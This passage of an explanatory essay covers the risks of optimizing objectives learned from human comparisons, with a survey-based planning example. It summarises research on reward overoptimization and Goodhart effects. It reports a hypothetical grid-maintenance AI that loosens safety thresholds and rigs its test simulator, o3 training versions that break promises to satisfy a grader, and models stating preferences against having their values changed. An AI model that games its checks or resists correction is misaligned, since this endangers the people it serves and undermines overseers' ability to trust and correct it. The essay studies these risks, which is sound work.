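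A better objection is that good things often support each other. People who fear the authorities may avoid doctors, so a planner who wanted a healthy population might have to protect freedom too. In the model, however, all attributes compete for the same resources. The objection probably holds for moderate improvements in health, but it is less convincing for the last few cases of disease, which an optimizer might be able to prevent only by controlling how people live.

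The shape of the function also affects how far the optimizer moves from familiar futures. A weighted sum of features scores highest at the extremes. A function that peaks at moderate levels, like those people chose as ideal in Hornsey's studies, could keep the optimizer closer to familiar futures.

### What happens when AI systems optimize learned objectives

AI companies have met this problem on a small scale, because they train chatbots on value functions fitted to people's comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quickly this training stops helping in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been very expensive, so they used a large AI model in place of people and treated its scores as the true value of each answer. They trained smaller models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized answers to score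 highly on the smaller models.

The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the optimizer simply generated many answers and picked the one with the highest score, the true score followed this formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chatbot's behavior has moved from where it started, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller model and its data. The true score peaks at d = α / 2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from picking the best of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

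More comparisons gave better results, although fewer than about 2,000 hardly helped. A larger chatbot did not over-optimize more than a smaller one. This is mildly reassuring, but only two sizes were tested, and a planner would worry about systems that can search much further. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate value function.

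Even if a function fits the survey data well, an optimizer can exploit its errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a function can be accurate on average for the comparisons people made, while optimization concentrates on options that the function greatly overrates. The plan that scores highest out of a million usually does so partly because the function overrates it.

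Newer work estimates how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive this upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of options that are relevant to the task, and σ is how much the options vary in true value. K is the amount of optimization, which equals the square of Gao's d. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so beyond a certain point more optimization doesn't help without more comparisons.

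If 1,000 people each make 30 comparisons and every option is relevant, the limit stops rising once the optimizer picks the best of about 160,000 plans. An AI system could easily search more than that. Collecting more data helps very slowly, because the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To double the gain from 1,000 comparisons, a researcher would need about a trillion.

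The formula assumes that each option's value is independent of every other's. People's values for similar futures are surely related, since someone who likes a two-day working week will probably like a two-and-a-half-day one. But chatbot answers also resemble each other, and the same pattern closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. The true scores again came from an AI model rather than from people.

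### When the errors are mild

Over-optimization is not inevitable. Suppose that a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. A plan that scores 6 points above average is then, on average, really 3 points above average. The true gain is only half the gain in score, but a wider search still leads to better plans.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of optimizing an imperfect score depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are very rare (a light-tailed distribution) and errors are independent of true value, optimization can keep producing real gains. If extreme errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), optimization can raise the score without limit while the true value is no higher than before.

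Suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One plan in 10,000 also has a loophole that adds at least 20 points to its score, and these bonuses vary so much in size that the largest almost always wins. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans will probably not find a loophole, and its choice will have a true value of about 2.5 on average. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring of 100,000 will almost certainly choose a plan for its loophole, and the average true value will be about 0.

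Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two models gave to chatbot answers. They examined the scores of thousands of random and computer-written texts, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too. This may help explain why training on comparisons has worked fairly well for chatbots.

A planner could also limit the size of errors by capping the score. This would not have helped in the example about health and freedom, where the score already cannot exceed 10. The errors there are not independent of true value, because the score overrates a future more as its people lose more freedom. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors and true value are probably not independent in practice either.

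In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish cases where further optimization is useless from cases where it is harmful, and prove that which one occurs can depend on the tail of the error distribution. A government could tolerate useless optimization, which would waste money but leave the country as it was.

### From a wasted search to a catastrophe

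Whether an average outcome is harmless depends on whether the average is taken over random behaviors or random goals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that random behavior is usually safe. A robot with an untrained control system falls over and lies there. But a highly capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve that goal, and hardly any possible arrangements would be good for people. The present world is much better for people than a random one, partly because they have spent thousands of years improving it.

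Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen when safety equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the system loosens the safety thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. These changes improve its score but raise the risk of a disastrous blackout. The operator could easily forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

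The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, a safe objective has to contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. The objective has to rank enough safe outcomes highly that the optimizer can reach at least one of them, because any single outcome may turn out to be unattainable. They suggest this could mean specifying millions or billions of outcomes for the grid.

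The proof's main weakness is that it assumes knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In a second version, similar outcomes share a value within a cluster, but learning about one cluster still reveals nothing about the others. Human values carry over much more widely. Someone who dislikes pain in Leisure will also dislike it on Mars. The proof therefore shows how a capable optimizer could cause a catastrophe, but not that an objective based on a large survey would lead to one.

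*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) proposes a way to measure how bad a result is. The measure compares the result with what would have happened if nobody had used the AI system, and with a course of events unrelated to what people want. The further a result falls from the first toward the second, the more catastrophic it is. In the example about health and freedom, if the unrelated course of events is worth 0, the fall from 4.0 to 3.16 is about a fifth of the way. This measure suits a government better than a comparison with the best possible result. An optimizer that stops at 8 units of health has missed the best division, which is 5 units of each, but has still helped.

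### Pleasing whoever gives the score

An AI system may also fail to pursue the objective that its developers trained it on. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats this as separate from the gap between the objective and what people want. During training, a process called a grader scores the system's work, and the system may learn to figure out what the grader will reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The versions came from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other set, the preferences were the other way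 around. The models then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. Training a different model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

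These were research versions without the safety training that companies normally add, so the percentages do not describe the models people use. But Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training may not remove the tendency, because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models, without any training for the task, earned high visible rewards in tests while doing poorly on safety goals that the reward left out. Training by trial and error did not fix this.

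If citizens rated an AI system's plans for Leisure, the system might learn to write plans that citizens like to read. This would be hard to detect, because nobody could check for decades whether the plans worked.

### Two attempts to optimize what a group prefers

DeepMind's "Democratic AI" project shows that optimizing collective preferences can work in a small setting. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In most versions of the game, one player received more coins than the others. In each of ten rounds, the players decided how many of their coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a set of rules then divided it among the players. An AI system had to design rules that people would vote for.

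The team first trained the system on virtual players that imitated how real people played and voted. New groups of people then played one game under the AI system's rules and one under rival rules, and voted on which to use in a final paid round. The AI system's rules won against all three standard alternatives:

| Rival rules | Votes for the AI system's rules |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
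| Players get back what they put in, plus the growth | 60.8% |
| Payment depends on the share of their own coins that players put in | 54.5% |

The winning rules were closest to the last alternative, but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. They also got 63.3% of the vote against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote they won.

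Koster and colleagues trained another AI system on virtual players who cared only about their own winnings. When players started with unequal amounts, its rules mostly paid the three poorer players, who formed a majority, and neglected the richer one. When real people played, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less. 57.2% of participants preferred the rules based on real behavior. Although the second system had optimized well, its rules failed with real people because its model of them was wrong.

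The project avoided several of the problems with described futures. People voted on rules they had experienced, the team could test its virtual players against real ones and retrain them, and the AI system could only divide coins. People in a real country can't try living in both Leisure and Health before they vote. A majority vote also gives little protection to minorities who, unlike the richer player, can't hurt everyone else by withdrawing.

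Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to give an AI model the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A language model answered questions on behalf of citizens whose profiles came from US census data. The team then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give the same answers as the assembly. On test questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

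This suggests that developers could transfer a group's preferences to a model with fairly few resources, if they had a real group's answers. It provides little evidence on whether the result would be safe to optimize, because the test questions were similar in form to the training questions and the model was a weak optimizer. After training, it chose its highest-rated option on open questions only 30% of the time.

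### Using the answers more cautiously

A planner could keep several possible objectives instead of settling on one. Russell argues that machines should remain uncertain about what people want, because uncertainty gives them a reason to ask and to accept correction. Suppose two functions fit the survey equally well: √x, which counts only health, and √x + √y, which also counts freedom. An optimizer that gives each an even chance of being right will choose 8 units of health and 2 of freedom, for a true value of 4.24, which is better than the starting point. If it gave the second function less than a one-in-three chance, people would end up worse off than they started.

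The optimizer would do even better if it asked for advice whenever the two functions disagreed. Both increase when the unused resources go into health, and they disagree only when the optimizer starts to take resources from freedom. But neither approach works if no function on the list includes freedom.

The government could also limit how hard the optimizer searches. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, some limited amount of optimization does better than none, even with very little information about what people want. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". But the government would have difficulty knowing when to stop, because it would have only the survey. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the true scores. AI developers often penalize a system for moving too far from its original behavior. In Gao's experiments, such a penalty had much the same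 effect as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail when errors have heavy tails.

In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary plans. In the example with loopholes, choosing from the top 1% would give an average true value of about 2.6, with a 1% chance of picking a plan with a loophole. This is much better than always choosing the highest-scoring plan, but a 1% chance of disaster would be far too high for an irreversible decision. The method also works only if most ordinary plans are safe.

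Widely shared judgments, such as "nobody should go hungry", could serve as constraints. In the example about health and freedom, a rule that freedom must not fall below 4 would stop the optimizer at 6 units of health, where the true value is 4.45. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if a robot holds constant every attribute its objective leaves out, and the objective assigns the right value to the others, any gain in the robot's score is a real gain.

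The government would need to know what to protect, and the 136 aspects of well-being that Benjamin and colleagues compiled would be a good start. But almost any policy makes something slightly worse for someone, so strict limits on all 136 might rule out every plan. The optimizer might also only appear to meet a limit, for example by changing how officials count hungry people.

Revising the objective step by step seems the most promising of these options. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people give the robot a new objective at regular intervals, based on what they care about most at that point. In the example, once there are 6 units of health and 4 of freedom, an extra unit of freedom is worth more than an extra unit of health. If people then switch the objective to freedom and stop the optimizer at 5 units of each, the true value reaches its maximum of 4.47.

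The method requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and not to sacrifice other things for no benefit. Without the second condition, the only way to guarantee that people don't lose is to switch the robot off immediately. The method also requires people to notice what is getting worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence from chatbots that retraining the value function on new feedback slows over-optimization but helps less with each round.

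The robot must also let people change its objective. Mazeika and colleagues found that, among the models they tested, larger ones stated stronger preferences against having their values changed. They stress that this does not show that models actively resist changes. Still, a government that planned to correct the robot's objective every few years would want strong evidence that it could do so.

### Asking people how an AI should choose its goals

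People who disagree about the future might still agree on how to set an AI system's goals. In a survey published in 2023, researchers asked 1,000 Americans about three imaginary AI systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. Participants read that each one was much smarter than people and very good at following its instructions. They said how far they would trust the system, or how far they agreed that it should work that way, if it got its instructions in each of these ways:

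- The company that made the AI decides.
- The AI follows the values of the people using it.
- The AI does what its users would do if they had a very long time to think.
- The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer.
- The AI considers many possible outcomes and takes the action it believes is best for society.

Considering outcomes for society did best overall, and letting the company decide did worst. Following the users' values was fairly popular except when the AI was a government adviser. Many people seem happy for an assistant to share its owner's values but do not want laws to depend on the values of whichever officials use the system.

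The researchers may be too hopeful in seeing this as a sign that people may accept an AI that works out better values instead of copying anyone's current ones. "Best for society" is vague enough for nearly everyone to support, much like "The AI should always do the right thing" in the earlier assembly. In related surveys by the same team, participants on average expected every method of settling moral disputes, from democracy to long reflection, to lead to the view they already held. People who disagree can't all be right about that, so some of their support might disappear once a method produced an answer.

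Support for AI judgment also depends on the question asked. In those related surveys, people were less confident of getting good policies if benevolent AIs made the decisions instead of humans.

The most popular instruction, to take whatever action the AI believes is best for society, would still have the AI optimize its own estimate of a societal objective, which could be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. Asking a wide range of people was somewhat less popular, but if the AI kept asking as its plans took effect, people could object while there was still time to change the plans.
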